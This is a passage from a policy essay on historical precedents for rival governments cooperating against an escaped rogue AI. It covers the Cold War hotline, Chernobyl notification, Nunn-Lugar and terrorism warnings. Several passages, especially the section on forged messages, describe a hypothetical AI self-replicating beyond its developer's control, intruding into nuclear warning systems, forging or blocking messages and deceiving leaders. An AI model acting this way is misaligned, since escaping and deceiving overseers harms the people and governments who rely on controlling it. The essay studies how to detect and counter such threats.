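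The line also helped to correct a false accusation. Soviet media had reported that American planes were fighting for Israel. Johnson complained to Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked their own naval crews in the Mediterranean, who confirmed that the planes had not taken part, and Soviet media dropped the accusation. Kosygin never told Johnson about the check, so American diplomats went on denying the story. Kosygin did not have to trust Johnson, because his own navy could check the claim. A warning about a rogue AI would be more useful if it included something the other side could check for itself.

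On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", if Israel did not stop. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows how quickly the hotline worked. Soviet operators sent the message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, Johnson had a translation at 9:05, and his reply left at 9:39. Two days earlier, a less urgent message had taken 43 minutes just to reach him.

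But Johnson could not learn from the hotline what was happening in Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, tried to find out through friendly governments. Johnson's advisers finally learned from a televised United Nations meeting that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. Meanwhile, Johnson answered Kosygin calmly but also sent the Soviets a signal by ordering an American fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that Helms expected Soviet submarines to report the turn to Moscow immediately.

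Fighting stopped that day, so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have intervened. Simon and Simon give more credit to level-headed American officials than to the hotline, which Kosygin had used to deliver an ultimatum. They add that the hotline went unused for more than three weeks before the war, when it might have done more good. They suspect that Soviet leaders wrote the first message in advance to gain time for their allies, because it was vague and did not mention the fighting in Syria and Jordan. This evidence is circumstantial, and they admit that Moscow may not have known about that fighting.

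On 6 June Kosygin asked over the hotline for a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, while his ambassador to the United Nations in New York accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson thought Kosygin now wanted to back away from what the ambassador had agreed to. Simon and Simon report that the Soviet foreign minister had authorised those terms as a fallback. Either way, the two leaders were exchanging messages faster than the Soviet government could coordinate its diplomats. In an AI emergency, Beijing could receive an American warning in seconds and still need hours to get it to the engineers who run the servers.

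### Agreements on when to warn

The hotline let leaders talk but didn't oblige them to. Under the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or related communications, if either could create such a risk.

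This is a good model for a rogue AI because governments had to report even incidents they could not explain. If two governments agreed to warn each other only about a confirmed loss of control, officials could spend days deciding whether one had occurred. The governments could instead agree to report signs that are easier to recognise, such as an AI copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, or an unexplained intrusion into nuclear warning systems.

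The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their movements and avoid simulating attacks. Their officers met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and kept meeting through most of the tense years that followed, partly because they were professionals discussing seamanship and had no authority to settle the wider disputes of the Cold War.

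In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices about missile launches and other matters that arms control treaties cover. Most of these messages are routine, so the staff have a reason to write when there is no crisis. They learn the forms and notice when a connection fails. Operators would get little practice on a channel used only for catastrophes.

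### The cyber hotline and the 2016 election

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended this system to cyberattacks. The risk reduction centres would carry urgent questions about hacking, technical teams would share signs of malicious software, and a secure telephone line would connect senior security officials. These measures were meant to stop either country from blaming the other for a third party's cyberattack.

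The best-known use of the centres came in 2016, after Russian intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and arranged their publication. On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the White House sent Moscow a message through the centres. American officials later told reporters that it warned Russia against further interference and promised to hold it to international law, including the law of armed conflict. One official thought the message was muddled because it did not spell out the consequences.

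The line delivered the message but couldn't make Putin stop, and the stolen emails continued to appear until the vote. American officials saw no attack on vote counting on election day, but nobody outside Russia knows whether Russia had planned one. Obama had also warned Putin in person in September, so we can't isolate the effect of this message.

The channel's original purpose fits a rogue AI better. If American investigators found strange software attacking a power grid, they could ask Moscow or Beijing whether it was theirs. A government that was also under attack would have good reason to answer honestly. But Russia had denied interfering in the election, and a government that has lied about one attack is harder to believe when it denies another.

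Rivals sometimes set up new hotlines even when relations are very bad. In 2022, early in the war in Ukraine, the United States and Russia opened one to reduce the risk of escalation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2024).

### When China did not answer

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a direct telephone line between their presidents. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a carefully worded letter of regret.

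The American and Chinese defence ministries got their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. American officials called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a weather balloon blown off course. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later explained that the United States, by using force, had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

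Refusing to talk is partly a form of protest. Chinese officials and analysts also argue that crisis lines protect American forces from the consequences of operating close to China, and sometimes compare the lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. In this view, China is safer if American commanders are a little afraid of an accident. Bureaucracy is probably another reason. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak before the party leadership has decided what happened and whom to blame, and taking a call in the first hour would require them to do so.

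These cases count against the idea that rivals will warn each other once they have a hotline and some procedures. In 2001 and 2023 the lines existed, but China would not use them. However, China lost little by staying silent, since it had the American plane in 2001 and the balloon was already in the sea in 2023. If an AI were spreading through Chinese networks, Chinese officials would badly want to know what the Americans knew. A more worrying case would be an AI that escaped from an American company and damaged China first. Beijing might then see an American call as an attempt to escape blame, and not answer while it decided how to respond.

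Relations between the two militaries have since improved. In November 2025 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two countries would set up military channels to prevent and calm confrontations, with the details still to be settled, according to the Hungarian news site 24.hu. The announcement does not prove that either country will answer a call. Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for usefulness in a crisis.

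Regular meetings are better evidence. The two countries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, naval and air officers met in Shanghai to discuss dangerous encounters and agree topics for 2027. Similar officers met under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the current talks have been easier to interrupt. They were suspended when the balloon appeared. China had halted them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

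The two militaries also disagree about what makes encounters dangerous. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reports that at an earlier round of the talks in May 2026, China's navy objected to close American reconnaissance. American officers want to make encounters safer, but Chinese officers would prefer to have fewer of them. A similar dispute could arise over the planned AI incident channel if China thought the channel was really meant to make reckless American development look responsible.

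### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A hotline works only if somebody wants to send a message. A government that has caused an accident may prefer to keep quiet, as Soviet officials did after the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk and again after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

Soviet authorities did not begin evacuating Pripyat, the town next to the plant, until about 36 hours after the explosion, and they told neighbouring countries nothing. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, detected radioactive particles on a colleague's shoes. They first suspected their own reactor. Then other Swedish stations reported radiation, and the wind direction suggested it came from the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a few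 sentences admitting the accident.

The Soviet government stayed silent partly because an admission would have embarrassed it after it had praised its reactors, and might have led to claims for compensation. Managers at the plant also gave their superiors radiation readings that were far too low, so for some hours Moscow didn't know how serious the accident was. All of this could happen after an AI escaped. A company might tell its government that it had the problem under control, and the government might delay warning a rival, hoping this was true.

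Later disclosure was easier because secrecy had already failed. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, also wanted a reputation for openness, and his country needed foreign medical and technical help. In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave a long account of the accident to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body in Vienna. They were speaking mainly to other engineers, who wanted to prevent another accident, and no foreign government brought a formal claim for compensation. Even so, the Soviet account mostly blamed the operators and played down serious flaws in the reactor's design.

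In September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If a country has an accident that may affect others, it must promptly tell them, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then supply information that helps them limit the damage. Governments agreed so quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines for sharing such information in 1985, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States. As with the hotline, a crisis prompted governments to adopt an idea that experts had already worked out.

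The convention does not require states to report nuclear weapons accidents, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. It also sets no penalty for failing to report. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied responsibility, and no government ever reported an accident there.

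Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident without Soviet cooperation, and that was probably more important than any promise to notify. Radioactive particles have a chemical signature and travel with the wind, but a rogue AI may leave fewer clues and could erase some of them. Better detection abroad would make governments more likely to report an escape promptly, because they would expect others to find out anyway. A duty to notify would still help an official who wanted to send a warning, because sending it would then be routine.

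### If the AI can forge the messages

Governments designed these hotlines to cope with each other's mistakes and with broken cables. A rogue AI might be able to read messages, block them or send false ones. It could falsely tell Washington that Beijing had disconnected its data centres, or send Beijing a fake threat from Washington.

The old hotline was well protected against forged messages. Under the 1963 memorandum, each government prepared the tapes of random characters that the other needed to decode its messages, and the two exchanged them through their embassies. Without the tapes, a forger could send only messages that decoded to gibberish.

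But a secret key does not by itself prevent tampering. If a message is a number *m* and the key is *k*, the machine transmits *m* + *k*. An intruder who controls the circuit and already knows *m* can substitute another message, *m*′, by adding *m*′ − *m* in transit. The receiver then subtracts *k* and gets *m*′. An AI that had read the draft on a White House computer would know *m*. Modern systems can prevent such tampering by attaching a code that only somebody with a second secret key can calculate. The receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match.

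The computers and people at each end would be harder to protect. An AI inside a government's network could change a message before anyone encrypted it, or alter the translation on the other side. In 1967 Thompson checked the Russian text himself to make sure Kosygin had really written "including military". A human translator with a paper copy would still be a sensible precaution. Simon and Simon note that the modern hotline can also carry email, chat and video. Video might reassure leaders who know each other, but an AI could imitate a leader's face and voice.

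Even a genuine message could be wrong, because the AI might have deceived the leader who sent it. The receiving government would need evidence from outside the affected networks. The fleet's turn in 1967 was a useful signal because Soviet crews could see it themselves. In an AI emergency, officials could visit a data centre to confirm that its power was off, or consult engineers they already knew from joint exercises. Those arrangements would take practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

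Blocking a hotline may be easier than forging messages on it. Regular tests would reveal a failure quickly, but each side might think the other had cut the connection before an attack. The two governments could agree beforehand to treat a failed test only as a signal to switch to a backup, such as an embassy officer carrying a paper note across the capital. The note might take an hour to arrive, about as long as Kosygin waited for Johnson's reply on 10 June 1967. That would be soon enough unless the AI was spreading very quickly.

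## Joint work to secure nuclear weapons and material

Helping a rival guard its nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for sharing technical evidence about a rogue AI (level 3), because it usually reveals more about how weapons work than a hotline warning does. In the 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about code locks for nuclear weapons, and from 1991 the United States paid to dismantle or secure much of the former Soviet arsenal. American scientists tried to start similar work with China's weapons laboratories, but made much less progress.

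### Code locks

Around 1960, some allied aircraft in Europe stood ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs on board, and little except a few guards could stop a pilot from leaving with one. American engineers developed the permissive action link, a lock inside a weapon that prevents it from arming until somebody enters a code. Senior commanders control the code, so a rebellious officer or a thief can't cause a nuclear explosion just by taking the bomb. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO.

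An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons also had coded locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech. The Americans could share the basic designs without revealing their codes or how a lock fitted into a particular warhead, details that might have helped somebody bypass the lock or copy the warhead.

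Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them more deeply into the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that rivals could share complex devices only if their engineers worked closely together and trusted each other, since each side risked exposing secrets.

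In 1982, China asked the United States for help with locks for nuclear weapons, but the Energy Department refused. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that Chinese hosts made the request to Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, when he visited their nuclear test site. Agnew took it to Washington, where department officials said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. He thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states to build weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

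Some clues about a rogue AI would be as easy to describe as McNaughton's lock. But if Chinese engineers had to study the inner workings of an American model to recognise a copy of it, they would need the kind of access that the United States refused to give.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in December 1991. Long-range weapons were left in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. American officials feared that unpaid guards might sell a weapon or some uranium without anyone noticing, because many sites had poor records of what they held. They also feared that scientists would sell their knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) describes American programmes meant to prevent such sales.

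Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget in the first year on a program to address the problem. Its purpose, according to Woolf's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001), was to help the former Soviet republics transport, store and eliminate nuclear weapons safely. Many of the program's first supporters regarded it as an emergency measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). Much of the money went to American companies, which supplied cutting machines, secure railway wagons and fences. This reassured Congress that the money was not being stolen in Moscow, but it annoyed Russians who had hoped for more of the contracts.

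Congress passed the law within months of a failed coup in Moscow, but Americans took much longer to get into secret sites. Under an agreement of June 1992, Russia protected American staff and contractors from taxes and most lawsuits, and let American officials check how Russians used the equipment. Americans could fairly easily watch Russians cut up missiles and submarines, because arms control inspectors already counted these. Warhead stores were more sensitive, and for years Russia's defence ministry kept Americans out of most of them. Congressional Research Service (2009) still listed Russia's willingness to give access to weapons facilities as a subject of debate. The Americans compromised by making a limited number of visits, and sometimes accepted photographs or video as evidence that Russians had installed the equipment. Russians dismantled the warheads themselves, without American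 observers.

The results were still large. The table uses figures from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces with the starting totals.

| Item | Total around 1994 | Dealt with by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
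| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |

The programme also improved security at all 24 weapons storage sites on its list. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that by October 2008 the programme had removed every nuclear weapon from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) found that 83 per cent of the Russian facilities storing weapons-usable material had received security upgrades.

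These figures measure the programme's activity, not how many thefts it prevented. A deactivated warhead has been taken out of service but not necessarily destroyed. The START arms control treaty would have required Russia to give up many of the missiles anyway, though Russia would have struggled to pay for the work in the 1990s.

### Selling weapons uranium as fuel

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons material over 20 years. Weapons uranium is typically about 90 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, while most power plants use fuel with less than 5 per cent. Russian plants diluted the weapons uranium with a much weaker grade. Diluting one tonne from 90 to 4.4 per cent takes about 29.5 tonnes of uranium at 1.5 per cent, so each tonne of weapons uranium made about 30 tonnes of fuel. Nobody could use that fuel in a bomb without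 enriching it again.

The deal suited both sides commercially. Russia had more weapons uranium than it needed and expected to earn about $12 billion. An American company bought the diluted uranium and resold it to power plants, so the plants, rather than the US government, paid most of the cost of removing thousands of bombs' worth of material. Russia had diluted 285 tonnes by 2007, according to The Foreign Service Journal, and the last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. For much of that time the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

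American monitors visited the Russian plants to check that the uranium came from weapons, and Russian monitors could visit American plants to check that it went into civilian fuel. Deliveries stopped for several months in 1998 and 1999 because Russia could not get an acceptable price for part of the uranium. The two countries settled the price dispute in March 1999, the same month NATO began bombing Yugoslavia despite furious Russian objections.

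Payments can change whether governments want to cooperate. In the pessimists' prisoner's dilemma, a government got 12 for holding back while its rival joined, 10 if both joined, 4 if neither did, and 0 for joining alone. Suppose each government promises to pay the other 5 for joining. If the rival joins, joining is worth 10 and holding back 7. If the rival holds back, joining is worth 5 and holding back 4. Joining is therefore better whatever the rival does, as long as both governments keep their promises.

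But shutting down data centres would produce nothing to sell, and neither the United States nor China needs cash as badly as Russia did in 1993. The two countries could promise to share the cost of the damage, but each would have to trust the other to pay once the AI was gone.

### How the work with Russia ended

In October 2012 Russian officials said they would not renew the 1992 agreement on its old terms when it expired the following June. Russia was richer by then and could pay for more of the work itself. It also disliked bearing nearly all the legal liability, letting foreigners into its military sites and being treated as a recipient of aid. Russia and the United States signed a narrower agreement in June 2013. Work to protect nuclear material continued, but Russia's defence ministry withdrew and carried on dismantling missiles without American help.

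After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended many contacts between the two countries' nuclear scientists. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that most of the remaining security work in Russia would stop. Russia was still willing to keep removing weapons-grade uranium from research reactors in third countries. Most of the joint smallpox work had also taken place in third countries.

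The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to each dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium from their weapons programmes. President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing hostile American actions and American failure to carry it out. The second complaint had some basis. The American plan to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel had become extremely expensive, and the United States had abandoned it and wanted to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. Russia objected that somebody could dig it up again. But Putin also set conditions unrelated to plutonium for resuming the agreement, including an end to sanctions and a reduction of American forces in eastern NATO countries. Russia withdrew from the agreement in 2025.

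The collapse did not undo the earlier work. The missiles had already been destroyed, and the diluted uranium was already in power plants. Progress against a rogue AI might be easier to reverse, because if the partners stopped cooperating after removing 80 per cent of the copies, the remaining copies could spread again.

### American and Chinese laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start American work with Russian and Chinese weapons scientists. This makes him exceptionally well informed, but he is also defending a policy he championed.

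When Hecker first visited China in 1994, he found that security at one of Beijing's main civilian nuclear institutes was lax or non-existent. He and his colleagues also suspected that Chinese warheads lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident. China's weapons scientists were interested in safety and security but mainly wanted to work on basic science. Hecker thought basic science was the best place to start, because working on it together would build trust for more sensitive subjects.

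The US government allowed only a narrow programme on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it, partly because they worried about spying. The programme still had some successes, including a week in Beijing in June 1998 when American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

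In 1999, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads. A separate panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought it had probably used them to inform its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel warned against ending scientific contacts. The evidence of spying came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995, two years before the first joint projects, so those projects can't have been the source of the leaked secrets. Earlier visits might have been, although Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations about Los Alamos.

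China cut off contact with the American laboratories anyway. In 2004 a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, was willing to resume if the Americans stated in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. An American official who favoured resuming could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Work between the weapons laboratories never restarted, largely because of that disagreement. Qian and his colleagues had reason to insist because many Chinese people believed the Cox report and thought their country's famous weapons scientists had relied on stolen secrets.

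Civilian work was easier to revive. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the venues. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. The centre opened in March 2016 and teaches people to guard, measure and track nuclear material. Hecker believes that this cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but elsewhere he admits that the Americans don't know how much of this work the military sites adopted.

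Official work has since stopped again. The NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, blames strategic competition. It helped hold an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts at the Beijing centre in July 2026. Thorpe, who works at the NTI, writes that these experts still agree on plenty even though official channels are not working.

China's weapons laboratories have worked with Russia's since the early 1990s, and were apparently still doing so in 2020. They seem to have focused on the science behind nuclear weapons, which the Americans had excluded from their own programme. Rivals may therefore be able to share dangerous knowledge once they stop seeing each other as the main enemy, but the United States and China increasingly see each other that way.

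### Weakness, time and personal contacts

Nunn-Lugar depended on unusual circumstances. Russia was weak, its economy was collapsing, and its leaders wanted good relations with the West. China is rich and strong, so it would be much less willing to let Americans inspect its military computers in exchange for money. The programme also took years to reach some of the most sensitive sites, and it shrank when Russia recovered and the old rivalry returned.

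However, the example counts against the pessimists' argument that a government will welcome its rival's weakness. In 1991 the United States paid to help Russia because a weak Russia might lose control of its weapons. If a rogue AI crippled China's ability to guard its data centres, the United States might likewise fear the AI more than it welcomed China's weakness. But China would have to accept American help, and Russia kept the Americans away from its warheads even when it was desperate.

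Supporters of cooperation can also reply that working relations between scientists have outlasted several political crises. American and Russian specialists kept working together through the 1999 war over Kosovo and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, American weapons scientists postponed a visit to China's test site but went in June 1990. The Cox report ended work between the laboratories, but John Lewis, a Stanford professor, kept his contacts in China's weapons programme and used them to bring Hecker back to Beijing in 2004.

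The cooperation that survived was often talk, which may not be enough. In a 2020 review cited by Hecker, Brad Roberts concluded that such unofficial nuclear dialogues had helped each side understand the other's terms and fears, but had not led to lasting policy changes or reduced mistrust much.

Still, discussion can change what experts regard as a danger. In 2004 Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. They were persuaded to prepare for it before the 2008 Beijing Olympics only after several visits and workshops, with evidence from the September 11 attacks and from material left at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. To convince their Chinese counterparts that an AI had escaped, American experts would need to have held most of their discussions about that danger before the escape.

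## Sharing terrorism warnings after 2001

Terrorist groups resemble a rogue AI more closely than smallpox or a damaged reactor does, because they plan attacks, hide and answer to no government. Since 2001, hostile governments have warned each other about these groups surprisingly often. The recipients did not always believe the warnings, and some that acted on them soon stopped.

### What changed after September 11

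Vladimir Putin was among the first foreign leaders to contact the White House after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Over the following weeks, Russia gave the United States intelligence on Afghanistan, sent more weapons to the Afghans fighting the Taliban, and accepted American bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, two former Soviet republics. Putin had his own reasons to help, since the United States was about to remove an enemy of Russia's at American expense. The Taliban had recognised the separatist government in Chechnya, where Russia was at war, and sheltered militants who threatened governments in Central Asia.

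Russia helped less as its rivalry with the United States returned. In 2005 Russia, China and their Central Asian partners called on the United States to set a date for leaving its bases in the region, and Uzbekistan expelled American forces that year. But Russia later let NATO send supplies to Afghanistan across its territory, and didn't stop until 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea.

American and Chinese officials argued in the spring of 2001 over the collision near Hainan. After the September 11 attacks they began regular talks on terrorism, and the FBI opened an office in Beijing in 2002. China later let American customs officers help identify suspicious cargo in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

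The United States, Russia and China also voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to cut off terrorists' money, deny them shelter and give other states early warning of attacks, but did not define who counted as a terrorist. The Council adopted it 17 days after the September 11 attacks, while governments took five months after Chernobyl to agree on a duty to warn about nuclear accidents.

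American intelligence agencies have a similar rule. They put more emphasis on sharing warnings about threats after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans, according to AP's *US warned Russia of terror attack 2 wks in advance* (2024). In 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formalized this practice in a directive, *Duty to Warn*. It requires agencies with credible and specific information about a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people to warn the intended victims or their protectors, whatever the victims' nationality. Officials can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger sources or operations. If they are unsure whether the information meets the threshold, they are supposed to send the warning.

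### Four warnings

The table compares four warnings that later became public.

| Warning | What the sender passed on | What was missing or wrong | What the receiver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to the United States, March 2011 | Tamerlan Tsarnaev's name and contact details, and a claim that he planned to join militants in Russia | His date of birth, and any sign of a plot in America | Investigated him for about three months, then closed the case |
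| United States to Russia, December 2017 | Enough to find people planning attacks in St Petersburg | Not public | Arrested seven suspects |
| United States to Iran, late December 2023 | The location of a planned Islamic State attack | Not public | Denied that it had received a warning |
| United States to Russia, 6 March 2024 | The group and a possible target, Crocus City Hall | The date | Took some precautions but did not stop the attack |

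Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 200. According to the Inspectors General (2014) of the American agencies involved, an FBI agent had followed up on the Russian warning by searching databases and interviewing Tsarnaev and his parents. But he did not ask about plans to travel to Russia, speak to Tsarnaev's wife or visit his mosque. The FBI closed the case in June 2011 and then wrote twice to the FSB, Russia's security service, asking for more information. The Inspectors General found no sign that the FSB replied before the bombing.

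In September 2011 the FSB sent the CIA essentially the same warning. American officials put Tsarnaev on a watchlist, but with wrong birth dates supplied by the FSB and a different spelling of his name from the one in the FBI's record. In January 2012 he flew to Moscow, much as the FSB had predicted, and nobody reopened the case. The agent later said that knowing about the trip would not have changed his decision, but his supervisor said that he himself would probably have reopened the investigation.

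Russia also withheld a recording of an intercepted telephone call until after the attack, according to Relevant's *Russia Withheld Information About Tsarnaev Marathon Bombing*, which draws on The New York Times. The article adds that American officials had thought Tsarnaev a much greater danger to Russia than to the United States. Washington Examiner's *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack* reports that the FBI's former representative in Moscow said the Russians were forthcoming on some things but ignored other questions. Distrust probably mattered less here than the warning itself, which gave little detail and concerned a different danger, and which the two services never properly discussed.

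The CIA's 2017 warning to Russia worked much better. The FSB arrested seven people it accused of planning a suicide attack in St Petersburg for the next day, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017). Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him, and the Kremlin said that the CIA's information had been enough to find the suspects. MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017) reports that Putin also promised to pass on any threats against the United States. The FSB acted on the tip even though the two countries were on bad terms over Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

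The United States has even warned Iran, with which it has no diplomatic relations. On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in Kerman at a commemoration of Qasem Soleimani, a general whom an American drone had killed four years earlier. American officials had warned Iran more than a week before the bombing, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack*. Bertrand's *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack* notes that they did so even though they blamed Iran for a recent increase in militia attacks on American personnel.

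*Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (Jhaveri, Ganzeveld and colleagues, 2024) reports that unnamed Iranian sources denied that any warning had arrived. An Iranian security official claimed that such a warning would have been meant to protect the United States from Iran's response. But Iran may have used the information to try to stop the attack, according to Iran Times (2024). The bombs exploded several hundred metres from Soleimani's tomb, on the road leading to it, so guards might have kept the bombers from getting closer. A government may use a rival's warning while publicly denying that it received one.

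### Moscow, March 2024

The CIA's station in Moscow told Russian officials on 6 March that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, was plotting an attack, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials told The Washington Post that they had named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, as a potential target, and had also mentioned a planned synagogue attack. On 7 March the FSB said it had prevented one. The American embassy publicly advised its citizens to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. A teenager who worked in the Crocus cloakroom later said that managers had briefed the staff and tightened security checks.

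No attack came in those 48 hours. On 19 March, two days after his re-election, Putin told FSB leaders that the Western warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and were meant to destabilise Russia. He also said their most important work was in Ukraine. Three days later, four gunmen killed 144 people at Crocus City Hall.

The two governments then argued about how good the warning had been. RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall* reports that the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said it was "too general", while the American ambassador called it "concrete, timely, and credible". The Americans had identified the right building but not the right day. Some of them suspected that Russian officers had relaxed after a few quiet days because they assumed the information was wrong.

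Hostility towards the sender can't be the whole explanation. Iran, Russia's partner, also warned Moscow days before the attack, using information from suspects it had arrested over the Kerman bombing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran alerted Russia to security threat before Moscow attack* (2024). Iran International's *Iran Tipped Off Russia To Moscow Terror Attack* reports that the Iranians could not name a place or time, but said that members of ISIS-K had already travelled to Russia. Russia's own security services had also acknowledged the threat from the group. Neither Iran's vague warning nor the more specific one from the United States prevented the attack on the concert hall.

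The American warning even led some people to suspect that the United States knew about the attack because it had arranged it. Asiedu and Jacobson (2024) rebut this claim in *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered*. Although the attack came from an enemy that Russia and the United States shared, Putin and other Russian leaders blamed it without evidence on Ukraine, which Russia was already fighting.

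These cases don't show how often warnings succeed, because they became public when a leader announced them, officials spoke to reporters or an attack led to an inquiry. Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *CIA's tip draws Putin's thanks; attack foiled, he tells Trump* (2017) points out that countries routinely share intelligence but presidents rarely thank each other for it in public. Putin had a motive to thank Trump publicly in 2017, since it showed that the two could work together. After Russia called the American warning too general, American officials had a motive to reveal that they had named Crocus. Warnings that stopped a plot may never become public, and neither may those that an agency decided not to send.

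### Who counts as a terrorist

Governments that agree to fight terrorism may disagree about who the terrorists are. China wanted help against Uyghur militants who sought an independent state in Xinjiang, its far western region. In 2002 the United States froze any American assets of one such group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), and joined China in getting the UN to list it. In its announcement, the United States blamed ETIM for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths. China had published the same figures that January but attributed the attacks to a range of Uyghur groups. Critics suspected that Washington had acted in return for Chinese support on other issues, particularly Iraq.

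American forces also captured 22 Uyghurs during the war in Afghanistan, held them at Guantánamo Bay, and let Chinese officials question them there in 2002. The United States later accepted that it had no reason to hold them, but refused to send them to China because they might be tortured. It spent years finding other countries to take them, and the last three left in 2013.

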